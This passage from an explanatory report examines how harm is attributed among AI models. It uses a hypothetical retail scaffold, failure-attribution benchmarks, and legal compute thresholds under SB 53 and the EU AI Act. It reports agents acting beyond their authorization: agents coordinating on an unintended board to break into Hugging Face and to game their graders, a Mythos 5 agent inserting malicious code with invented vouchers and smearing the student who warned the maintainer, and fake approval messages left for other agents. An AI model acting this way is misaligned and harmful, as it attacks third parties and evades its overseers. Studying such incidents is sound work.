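For a scaffold, the natural total to divide is the chance of the harm, because language models choose their outputs partly at random and the same night could have ended differently. Suppose the retailer reruns the night many times with every combination of real and replacement models. Each replacement is a compliant stand-in, meaning a model that does the same job but tries to stay within the law. The results, which are invented, look like this:

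| Real models | None | P | E | R | P, E | P, R | E, R | P, E, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the break-in | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

E on its own occasionally attempts a break-in that the compliant reviewer misses. P and R together sometimes get the compliant executor to break in, perhaps because P's plan makes the step look authorized. Three models can arrive in six orders:

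| Order of arrival | Added by P | Added by E | Added by R |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, E, R | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| P, R, E | 0 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| E, P, R | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| E, R, P | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| R, P, E | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| R, E, P | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

The shares add up to 0.80, the chance of the break-in with all three real models.

Replacing P alone cuts that chance from 0.80 to 0.20, and replacing E or R alone cuts it to 0.10. So each developer's model looks responsible for at least three quarters of the risk when we replace only that model. The three reductions add up to 2.00, which is two and a half times the original risk. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same double counting for steps within one agent's run and also uses the Shapley value to correct it.

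After the correction, it would be hard to call any of the three contributions immaterial, so the numbers fit the contributor reading well. They are almost no help to someone who has to name a single model, because E has the largest share by only 0.01. That margin is too small to decide which company reports a $1.3 billion loss.

Researchers have applied the method to related problems. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses it to measure how much an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules each contribute to its performance. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) use it to allocate responsibility when outcomes are partly random, and prove that the allocation has properties such as fairness and consistency.

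### How the stand-in changes the shares

Those proofs don't tell an investigator what to put in a model's place when removing it. A compliant stand-in was only one option. Suppose the stand-in for R approves everything, as if the retailer had no reviewer, and suppose R did no better than that on the night. Or suppose the stand-in for E is a typical commercial executor that turns out to behave exactly as E does. The same eight numbers then give these shares:

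| Stand-ins | P | E | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three compliant | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Reviewer that approves everything, others compliant | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Typical executor, others compliant | 0.34 | 0 | 0.44 |

In the last row the shares add up to only 0.78. The other 0.02 is the risk that remains when all three models are replaced, so it belongs to none of them.

R accounts for about a third of the risk when compared with a good reviewer, and for none of it when compared with no reviewer. This reflects the earlier disagreement about whether a model that only fails to object has contributed, and the arithmetic doesn't resolve it. The last row is more troubling. Developer B's share falls to zero there because other companies' executors are just as reckless. Choosing a stand-in amounts to choosing a standard of conduct, so an investigator would do well to choose it before seeing the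 results and to report how the alternatives would change them.

The same problem arises elsewhere. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) examines using Shapley values to explain a single model's predictions. People often justify this method by a theorem that only the Shapley value satisfies certain reasonable conditions. The paper finds that the calculation can be set up in many ways, and that the results differ so much that this uniqueness result is "meaningless". *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that keeping or removing a subset of agents does not fully define what is being attributed.

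### What replay requires

To measure each model's contribution, the retailer would have to rerun the night's events in a simulated environment, using the saved inputs and the exact model versions.

The inputs are everything each model had available when it made its decision. Shah lists these as the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tool descriptions and the full message history. The example has three sets of these inputs. A developer that kept only its own model's requests could replay that model but not the whole scaffold.

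The exact version matters because a different model will often choose differently. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) tested this with agents that had failed at simulated tasks, using several models to find the point in each run where an intervention would help most. In a simulated household, other models chose the same point as the agent in 86–90% of cases, because one action was usually the obvious fix. In a simulated online shop, there was no obvious fix. In one comparison there, intervening at the points another model chose added 0.10 to the agent's reward, while intervening at the points the agent chose added 0.17. If developer A has retired the version of P that ran that night, a newer P may be a poor substitute.

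A simulated environment is necessary because the retailer can't break into the payment processor again. Shah similarly restricts the method to mock tools because real ones have lasting effects. But the simulation must respond to commands that nobody issued on the night of the break-in. If a replayed E tries a different server, someone has to decide what that server would have sent back, and a wrong guess could create or prevent a break-in. A model might also behave differently if it recognizes it is in a simulation.

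Even restoring a saved state can introduce errors. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states from an agent benchmark in which tools sometimes fail at random. They used a fixed program in place of a language model to remove one source of variation. Restored copies of the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had omitted the position of the random number generator, and once they saved that too, every difference disappeared.

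Replays that agree with one another may all be wrong in the same way. To check for this, investigators should compare an unedited replay with the original run and publish how often they match. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that none of the existing methods they reviewed had done this. The final score was the same in every case, so an investigator who compared only the outcomes would have missed the problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether errors of this size would change what a language model does.

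### From one history to a distribution

Even a faithful replay can end differently from the original because a model's outputs are partly random. Shah notes that a hosted model can vary even at its least random setting, since rounding differs slightly with how the provider groups requests, whereas a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed repeats itself exactly. This favors developers, who hold the weights, over customers such as the retailer.

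The usual method is to rerun the same situation many times and count the outcomes. If the break-in happens in 10 of 100 reruns, the estimated chance is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5.5% to 17%. If the values in the example were the true ones, the retailer would need roughly 1,900 reruns of each combination to distinguish E's share of 0.29 from R's 0.28. Three models have eight combinations and twenty have more than a million, so Shah averages over a random sample of orders instead of all of them.

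The result also depends on what the investigator changes in each rerun. Shah's basic operation, called resampling, has the same model make one decision again and lets the run continue. This also resamples every later decision, so an early, irrelevant step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the latest step where resampling still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain.

Resampling is a good way to find the moment when the run could still have gone differently, but it can be misleading about the model. If R approves break-ins every time, resampling its decision changes nothing, so the most reckless reviewer possible appears to have had no effect. Resampling shows whether luck mattered at that step, but to learn whether the choice of model mattered, the investigator has to put a different model there, which Shah's system also allows.

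The distribution describes what the scaffold tends to do, which may differ from what it did on the night of the break-in. If the chance of a break-in with all three real models had been 0.02 instead of 0.80, the shares would be tiny, but the processor would still have lost $1.3 billion. Because the shares divide the risk, using them to divide the damage needs its own justification.

### Finding the responsible step from a transcript

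Because replay takes a lot of compute, much of the research on automated failure attribution gives a transcript to a language model and asks it what went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Shaokun Zhang and colleagues, 2025) set out this task and introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 transcripts of multi-agent systems that failed at tasks such as answering research questions. For each transcript, experts marked the earliest step whose correction would have made the task succeed, and the agent that took that step.

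Three methods were tested: showing the model the whole transcript at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking it which half contained the mistake. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and only 14.2% for identifying the step where the mistake occurred.

Results have improved a lot since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) first works out which steps used information from which earlier ones, then traces how an error spread and assesses whether fixing each of up to four candidate steps would have made the task succeed. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did about as well or better by only prompting newer models. The table gives accuracy in percent on the dataset's two parts.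 Transcripts in the hand-crafted part are generally longer.

| Method | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, automatically generated | Step, automatically generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole transcript at once, as tested by Liao and colleagues | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| Error tracing by Liao and colleagues | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
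| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted by Zheng and colleagues | 78.6 | 39.3 | 61.9 | 46.0 |
| Claude Opus 5, prompted by Zheng and colleagues | 82.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 | 50.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted by Zheng and colleagues | 67.9 | 35.7 | 65.1 | 52.4 |

Small differences between the percentages that Zheng and colleagues report mean little. The percentages are consistent with a test set of only 28 hand-crafted transcripts, in which one transcript would change a score by 3.6 percentage points.

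Results also vary widely between benchmarks. *ReCast* (2026), a method that learns to represent each step for attribution, ranks the right step first in 84% of cases on one benchmark but 27% on part of another. An engineer can use a tool that is right half the time because they can check its suggestions, but its output would be weak evidence in a dispute between two developers.

Agent-level accuracy overstates how well a model can diagnose a failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that GPT-4o, given whole hand-crafted transcripts, named the right agent 60% of the time but the right step only 7% of the time, so it often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason.

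Step-level scores can be inflated too. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) presents a benchmark built from simulated customer-service tasks, on which a rule that always names the last step is right 67–96% of the time, regardless of what the steps contain. Most failures in the benchmark were omissions, where the agent gave up, and by convention the label goes on the point where it gave up. Only 66 of 596 failures had a decisive step that replay could confirm, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

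Failures are easier to attribute when the records are more complete. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that a developer could not reliably attribute the failure in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, because the transcripts contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. They collected 220 failures with complete records. An agent that could search those records identified the step responsible for the failure 30% of the time, compared with 17% without the inputs and the description of the system. The 30% rose to 33% when the agent could also rerun the system to test its hypotheses.

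The experts who label such cases don't always agree either. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes the assumption that every failure has one determinate cause. *Who&When Pro* avoids relying on expert judgment by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting an error. This method produced 12,326 failures whose origin is known. However, an inserted error may be easier or harder to spot than a natural one.

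### Why a mistake is different from a harmful act

Even a perfect score on these benchmarks would not show that a tool could identify which model carried out a cyberattack. The benchmarks consist of tasks that agents failed, but a harmful act can help an agent succeed. If the break-in got the retailer the records it needed to settle the dispute, there was no failure to explain. Liao and colleagues look for the step that led the run away from what the user asked for, so their method may miss a break-in that helped accomplish it.

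The earliest mistake behind a failure may be innocent. Suppose a fourth model, which reads invoices, misread a date that evening, and the dispute arose only because of that error. With the right date, P would never have planned a break-in. The invoice reader could then be the responsible agent under Who&When's rule, and an engineer would be glad to know about its mistake. But hardly anyone would say it had engaged in a cyberattack.

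The benchmarks also use different rules for reviewers. In the original example, the decisive step under Who&When's earliest-step rule is P's plan. Chen and colleagues treat a mistake as recoverable while a later component still has the job of catching it, so under their rule the decisive step is R's approval. Either rule is reasonable for debugging, but in a legal dispute, using the second rule instead of the first would move responsibility from developer A to developer C without any change in the facts.

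An "agent" in these benchmarks is a role in the scaffold, such as a planner or a web browser. One model can fill several roles, and a company can change the model behind a role without changing the role's name. A tool can therefore correctly name the planner without establishing which model filled that role.

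## Harm produced by many interacting agents

The retailer's engineers decided which model would plan, which would act and which would review, but nobody assigned such roles in the intrusion into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone on its own hacking exercise, but the agents organized themselves through a message board that the company had never intended to exist. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Those figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, wrote after six days at OpenAI.

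In its own technical report, OpenAI mostly attributes acts to models, while Wijk and colleagues mostly follow individual agents under the names the agents gave themselves. The two accounts agree on most of what happened, but the choice between models and agents as the unit affects who seems responsible.

### How the agents found one another

The exercises came from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. In some tasks, the flaw does not allow a break-in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so the agents looking for help were mostly those with little chance of succeeding honestly.

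All the agents used OpenAI's internal service for software packages, and some found that they could also leave text there for others to read. Agents had been doing this since May, in training and in earlier tests. Their heavy use crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the old messages, and then resumed testing with tens of thousands of agents running on several models.

On the evening of July 8, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 started what became the main board, with a request for help on an impossible task. Within hours, more than 50 agents were posting there, and by July 13 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Another board had already been running for about five hours when PHASEONE10841 started the main one, and the agents would probably have gathered there instead, so it would be wrong to treat PHASEONE10841 as the cause of all this.

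About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget took over PHASEONE10841's notes. This successor became a leading coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with its share falling from roughly 20% on July 9 to 5% by July 11. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the successor.

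That is a lot of influence for one run among 1,200, but the run was far from being in command. Most of the successor's assignments were about ways to fool the software that the agents believed would score their exercises, and were not directly related to Hugging Face. The successor sent some assignments during the attack, but other agents did most of the coordinating.

### From exposed credentials to Hugging Face's servers

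The attack grew out of the work on scoring. PHASEONE10841 had found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked on the board whether anyone had credentials. On July 10, an agent called 38148c found some Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public internet and posted them for the others. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data, including credentials for the company's production systems. Another agent reproduced this and posted the result, and hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing to join the attack.

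That afternoon an agent called JAN183411 became the first to run its own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. Other agents reused what was on the board and went further. By OpenAI's count, its agents eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

The but-for test is a poor way to decide which run caused the intrusion. Many agents had been attempting the same step as JAN183411 since about noon, and at least one later repeated it on a different server. If JAN183411 had crashed that morning, another agent would probably have got in by the evening. JAN183411 is much like Suzy, whose rock reached the bottle first. With so many agents ready to take each step, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility would be close to zero for almost any single run, even though the runs together carried out the whole intrusion.

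The leaders were replaceable too. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, probably because an outside process ended their runs. By early that day, all eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone. Activity fell sharply, but the attack continued. The remaining agents copied Hugging Face's source code and altered a private repository before the company locked them out on July 13.

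### How OpenAI divided the conduct between two models

OpenAI concluded that two of its models took part. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and the other was a research prototype that only a small number of its staff used. OpenAI had trained the prototype for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. It describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so both are presumably frontier models under the state laws.

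The company's shorter public statement, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes the incident as "primarily driven" by the internal model. The technical report supports this with a list of acts for each model, the most important of which are these:

| | Internal research model | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| User credentials | Found 14 exposed credentials and posted them | Confirmed that exposed credentials worked and created a repository with them |
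| Hugging Face's servers | Obtained the first internal data, built a tool for controlling servers remotely and gained administrator-level access | Ran commands on one server, using a method that other agents had already used; its attempts to go further failed |
| Private data | Took private datasets and entered code repositories and the company's messaging platform | Copied a small number of rows from one private dataset and read ten protected rows from another |
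| Other organizations | Took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and used an account on a further platform for storage | Added a label to an existing repository on that further platform |
| Message board | Took part | Took part |

OpenAI does not define "primarily driven", which could refer to the number of agents, the steps that mattered most or the amount of damage. Going by this list, the internal model contributed most by all three measures. This conclusion is convenient for OpenAI because it places most of the blame on a prototype that no customer will ever use, but the evidence seems to support it.

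"Primarily" ranks the two models, but under the state laws it matters only whether a frontier model engaged in the listed conduct. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol used other people's credentials, ran commands on a stranger's server and copied private data. Almost everyone would call that a cyberattack if those agents had acted alone, and it is still one even though another model did more. The better answer is therefore that both models engaged in the conduct. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of the total harm is a separate question, and it was probably small.

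The table also makes the division look more complete than it is. The figure of 41 servers covers agents running on either model. OpenAI attributes several steps only to "an agent" or "a workload", including the first time an agent ran its own commands on Hugging Face's systems.

### What the outside researchers found

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the internal model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. They cannot rule out a small amount of activity from other models, whereas OpenAI states that there were only two. The accounts differ because OpenAI and the outside researchers could check different evidence. The researchers worked from about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, all from these two models. They took a random sample of messages from the board, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that the agents in their transcripts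 accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. A third model could be responsible for some of the rest, but it could not have done much on the board.

The 95% is a share of the agents, not of their causal contribution. One agent that finds a way in contributes more than fifty that look around afterwards. The figure also depends on how many copies of each model OpenAI chose to run. If OpenAI had launched ten times as many agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, that model's share would presumably have been higher, even with the same character.

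The two models can be roughly compared by the share of agents that joined an attack after reaching the board. OpenAI searched for transcripts showing use of the board, and the ones it selected came from 1,074 agents on the internal model and 122 on GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, that is about 35 agents, or 29% of the 122. The same calculation gives 62% for the internal model. These estimates use rounded numbers, and the two groups may have differed in when they ran and how large their budgets were. Still, they suggest that agents on the internal model were more likely to join an attack once they had found the board, which is closer to what people usually want to know when they ask which model was responsible.

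### The run, the model or the group

Treating each run as the actor has some merit, because a run has its own instructions and history and makes its own choices. Wijk and colleagues found one agent that recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. That run did nothing wrong, but judging the model as a whole would group it with the runs that attacked Hugging Face.

But it was also an exception. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. When copies of the same weights behave this consistently, the weights explain much of that behavior. OpenAI's review of the internal model's training supports this. In one of the training runs behind the model, agents did more out-of-bounds probing of computer systems as training went on. They also engaged more often in the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication, such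 as sharing data they were not supposed to share.

The state laws treat the model as the unit, so what a run does counts as the model's conduct. A large number of agents therefore does not make it harder to attribute conduct to a model. If all 700 attackers had run on the internal model, naming the model would have been as easy as it is with one agent. Attribution is harder here because a second model was involved, even with a share of only 5%.

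Attributing the harm to the model leaves out the setting in which it ran. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym exercises. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the scaffold and instructions from OpenAI's commercial products. A model may therefore have a strong tendency to attack in one scaffold and almost none in another. The laws also require proof that the developer's own activity contributed to the harm. This would be easy to prove because OpenAI chose the scaffold, set the impossible tasks and provided the shared service.

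OpenAI calls the incident the "first known case of an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". There is good evidence for this description. The agents divided the work into specialties and developed conventions for reserving shared resources and vetoing one another's plans. Some ended their own runs early, giving up their chance of completing the task, to obtain information that only the others could use. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even if it ran for a very long time.

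The agents' coordination was also patchy. One agent announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Another complained that someone had overwritten its work despite a request to hold off. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

It is also hard to determine which agents belonged to the group. Counting only the 700 that attacked may leave out agents whose earlier discoveries the attackers relied on, while counting all 1,200 that used the board includes agents that only wanted help with an exercise. Human conspirators have to agree to the crime. Some attackers did something similar when they accepted assignments to break into a server, but others used a password they found on the board without having agreed to anything.

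Of the three units, the group probably best describes what happened, because the agents broke into Hugging Face together. In law, it has the same weakness as the retailer's scaffold: nobody trained the group, so it is not a frontier model. This would have mattered little here, because OpenAI had developed both models known to have taken part and would have had to report a large enough harm anyway.

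It would still help to know how the week would have gone without one of the models. The attack would very likely have taken almost the same course without GPT-5.6 Sol. It might never have started without the internal model, although agents on GPT-5.6 Sol could repeat a break-in once someone had shown them how. Nobody can test this at present, because OpenAI has encrypted the internal model and says even its own researchers cannot access it. A rerun would also have to reproduce hundreds of agents reading one another's messages, and one different message on the first evening could change what followed.

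### Whether hundreds of runs are a single incident

The agents started at different times, ran separately and took a vast number of actions. Even so, "single incident" seems the natural description of the intrusion itself, just as a bank robbery by 700 people is still one robbery. The intrusion had one main victim and lasted about three days, and the agents passed credentials and access from one to the next.

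It is less obvious where the incident ends. On July 19, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, agents in a separate test found keys and code that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service. The July 19 agents ran on a third model, a different internal one, which may explain why Bloomberg counted three. OpenAI treats this episode as separate from the Hugging Face intrusion because it did not contribute to the intrusion. That is true, but the July 19 agents relied on material left by agents from the earlier activity.

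As with the break-ins at sixty companies, how incidents are counted could decide whether the damage passes $1 billion. One option is to count everything that grew from the same leftovers as one incident.

However, reusing what earlier agents left behind cannot be enough on its own to make later acts part of the same incident. Criminals use leaked passwords for years, and nobody treats all the break-ins that use the same password as one event. A sensible test would probably also consider how close together the acts were and whether the later agents were continuing the earlier agents' work. July 19 is a borderline case on that test, because the later agents were doing the same kind of exercise and attacking the same service, but they ran on another model and the main attack had already ended. A developer writing its own account has an obvious reason to describe a borderline case as several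 small incidents rather than one large one.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

All the models known to have acted in the July incident at OpenAI were OpenAI's own. In a smaller incident in Britain the same month, one company's model used what another company's model had left behind.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. On July 28, its staff found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run.

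In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, which it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It invented people to vouch for the code. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) identifies Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, as the person who warned the project's maintainer. The agent tried to discredit Demir from a second account, so anyone counting accounts would have mistaken one agent for two participants. At Hugging Face, the same method would have counted too few agents, because many of them shared the same stolen credentials.

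AISI ran Mythos 5 in 43 of the runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 35. Mythos 5 crossed the line in nine of its runs, about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one, which accounted for both of its actions. Comparing the models by these rates assumes that the runs were independent, and they were not. AISI stresses that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents". Most came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. One agent also posted public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left behind. Later agents found and used these, so an agent's actions in one run could raise the count for the runs that followed.

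At least one later agent ran on another developer's model. In a statement about tests by outside partners, OpenAI (2026) wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub that "another lab's agent had left publicly accessible". GPT-5.6 Sol used the token while looking for a way into the simulated network. OpenAI does not name the other lab, but AISI attributes all the other unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5, so the token very probably came from an agent running on Anthropic's model.

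On the executor reading, the reuse of the token is the conduct of GPT-5.6 Sol alone. On the contributor reading, it matters why the token was there. OpenAI's wording fits both an agent that left the token out with an invitation to use it and one that was merely careless. Leaving it with an invitation would be like posting on the message board, while carelessness would be more like dropping a key in the street.

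The retailer chose to connect models P, E and R, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI chose to connect their models, and AISI did not intend one agent to build on another's work. If a similar interaction caused a catastrophe, Anthropic would probably need AISI or OpenAI to tell it that its model was connected to what OpenAI's model did. In this case, AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Agents can also mislead one another. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report in which an agent leaves a fake message for the next AI agent, claiming that someone had already approved the malicious code and it was only waiting to be added. If a later agent had believed this and added the code, it would have unknowingly carried out the last step of an attack. When a person tricks an innocent courier into delivering a bomb, criminal law treats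 the bombing as the act of the person who arranged it. By that principle, the model that left the message would be responsible for the attack, whereas under the executor reading, the model that believed it would be.

### The flash crash of 2010

A comparable dispute followed the stock market crash of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Trading algorithms owned by many firms had been reacting to one another, with no message board and no common purpose. Investigators could see who had traded what because the exchange that handled the main stock-index futures recorded each trade and the account behind it, but they still disagreed about the cause.

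Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission pointed to one large seller in their September 2010 report on that May's flash crash. Its algorithm was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the algorithm sell faster. CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, objected that the seller had accounted for less than 9% of the volume while its orders were being filled.

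Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2011) argued that trading had been growing riskier for market makers for hours before the 2010 Flash Crash, until many of them withdrew. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017) found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change how they traded as prices fell, which makes it hard to single out anything they did that afternoon as the cause. The seller's algorithm and the high-frequency traders' algorithms all did roughly what their owners had designed them to do.

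In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, alleging that his deceptive orders had contributed to the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2017) studied the order data and thought it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. By then Sarao had pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing (placing orders with the intention of canceling them), neither of which required proof of what had caused the crash.

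## Fine-tuned, distilled and open-weight derivatives

In the incidents described so far, every model that acted came straight from the company that trained it, but many models in use don't. Anyone can download an open-weight model, train it further and run the result, and some developers sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service. If such a derivative attacks someone, both the original developer and whoever trained it further have shaped its weights. An investigator then has to ask both whose model it was and whose training made it dangerous.

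### How companies make derivatives

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model, called the base, on new examples, such as a few thousand customer-service conversations. It can adjust all the weights slightly, or leave them unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter. Further training is the same process on a larger scale. It may use billions of words of new text, or a long period of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behavior that scores well.

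Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. Developers also shrink models by rounding the weights (quantization) or removing parts of the network (pruning). All these derivatives start from the base model's weights, so they keep its knowledge, abilities and most of its habits, except where new training changes them.

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights, and a company can distill a closed model that it can only query. The student mostly picks up what the outputs show, such as a style of reasoning or a readiness to refuse certain requests.

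### Counting the computation under SB 53

SB 53 has no term for derivative models, so its treatment of them depends on two definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. The count includes "the original training run", later reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and any other "material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power on that model to pass the same threshold.

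The first definition depends on the model's history and the second on what one person spent. They give different results when the training is split between companies.

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a base model trained with 2×10^26 operations. A small company fine-tunes it with another 10^23, and the derivative, running unsupervised, carries out a cyberattack that causes $2 billion in damage. The derivative is probably a frontier model, because slightly more than 2×10^26 operations went into its weights and the main definition doesn't depend on who performed them. The phrase "a preceding foundation model" also fits a base made by someone else.

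One reply is that "the developer" means a single company, so one company's original training run cannot be added to another's fine-tuning, and the derivative would count as having used only 10^23 operations. The other reply is that a foundation model must be "designed for generality of output", and a derivative built only to process insurance claims arguably isn't. This second argument might work for a very narrow product, but a model that can carry out a large cyberattack is evidently still quite general.

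The small company is almost certainly not a frontier developer, because it used a thousandth of the required computing power. The base developer is one, and its "development" probably covers the derivative, since it did 99.95% of the training. Even if the derivative counts as a different model, the base developer deployed the base model by publishing its weights, because deployment includes making a model available for "modification". As the retailer's case showed, the act doesn't clearly require that the harmful conduct come from the model whose deployment contributed to the harm.

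So the base developer may well have to report an attack by a model it has never seen. It could still argue that its contribution was immaterial if the small company could have fine-tuned any of several similar bases with the same result. It may also not know about the attack, because no one has to tell a publisher of open weights what others have made from them. California's 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

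Suppose one company trained a base model with 0.9×10^26 operations and a second company trained it further with another 0.2×10^26. If we add the two together, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the derivative is a frontier model. But neither company is a frontier developer, because each used less than the threshold of 10^26. Catastrophic risk has to come from "a frontier developer's" activity, so an attack by this model would fall outside the definition no matter how much damage it did.

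A court could try to close this gap by counting the computation the second company inherited as its own. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, and those include the original training run. But the small company in the first case would then also be a frontier developer, as would a student who spent $100 fine-tuning a large enough open-weight model. The drafters seem to have written "the person has used" to avoid this result.

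| How the count works | 2×10^26 base: is the derivative a frontier model? | 2×10^26 base: who reports | 0.9×10^26 base: is the derivative a frontier model? | 0.9×10^26 base: who reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training counts toward the model, but each company is credited only with its own | Yes | Base developer | Yes | Nobody |
| All training counts, and a modifier is credited with what it inherited | Yes | Both | Yes | Second company |
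| Only one company's training counts | No | Nobody | No | Nobody |

The reading in the first row fits the wording best. Its gap is narrower than it looks, because a person's status as a "frontier developer" doesn't depend on which model is in question. If the second company has separately trained another model using more than 10^26 operations, it is already a frontier developer, and in working on the derivative it is developing a frontier model.

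Distillation leaves a wider gap because the student model has its own training run, and the teacher's run can hardly be called the student's "original training run". A company could therefore use a tenth of the computation to distill a frontier model into a student that does most of the same things, and the student would not count as a frontier model. New York's original RAISE bill addressed this by also counting a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

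### The European one-third guideline

The European Union's AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, which usually means the company that developed it and put it on the market. The act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats it as an indication of such a change if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

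A third of the 2×10^26 base's compute is about 6.7×10^25 operations, almost 670 times the small company's 10^23. For the 0.9×10^26 base, the threshold is 3×10^25, and the second company used two thirds of that, 2×10^25. Neither modifier becomes a provider. But both base developers are already providers, and both bases are far above 10^25, the level at which the AI Act presumes that a model belongs to its most heavily regulated class. In the second case, the base developer therefore has duties under the European rule, while probably nobody does under SB 53. The European duties concern the base, though, and it is less clear how far they extend to another company's modifications.

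Whether the second company becomes a provider can also depend on whether the base developer keeps its training compute secret. A modifier that doesn't know the base model's training compute, and can't estimate it, must use a fixed threshold instead. For a base model in the most regulated class, that threshold is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24. The second company's modification is six times that threshold, which would make the company a provider.

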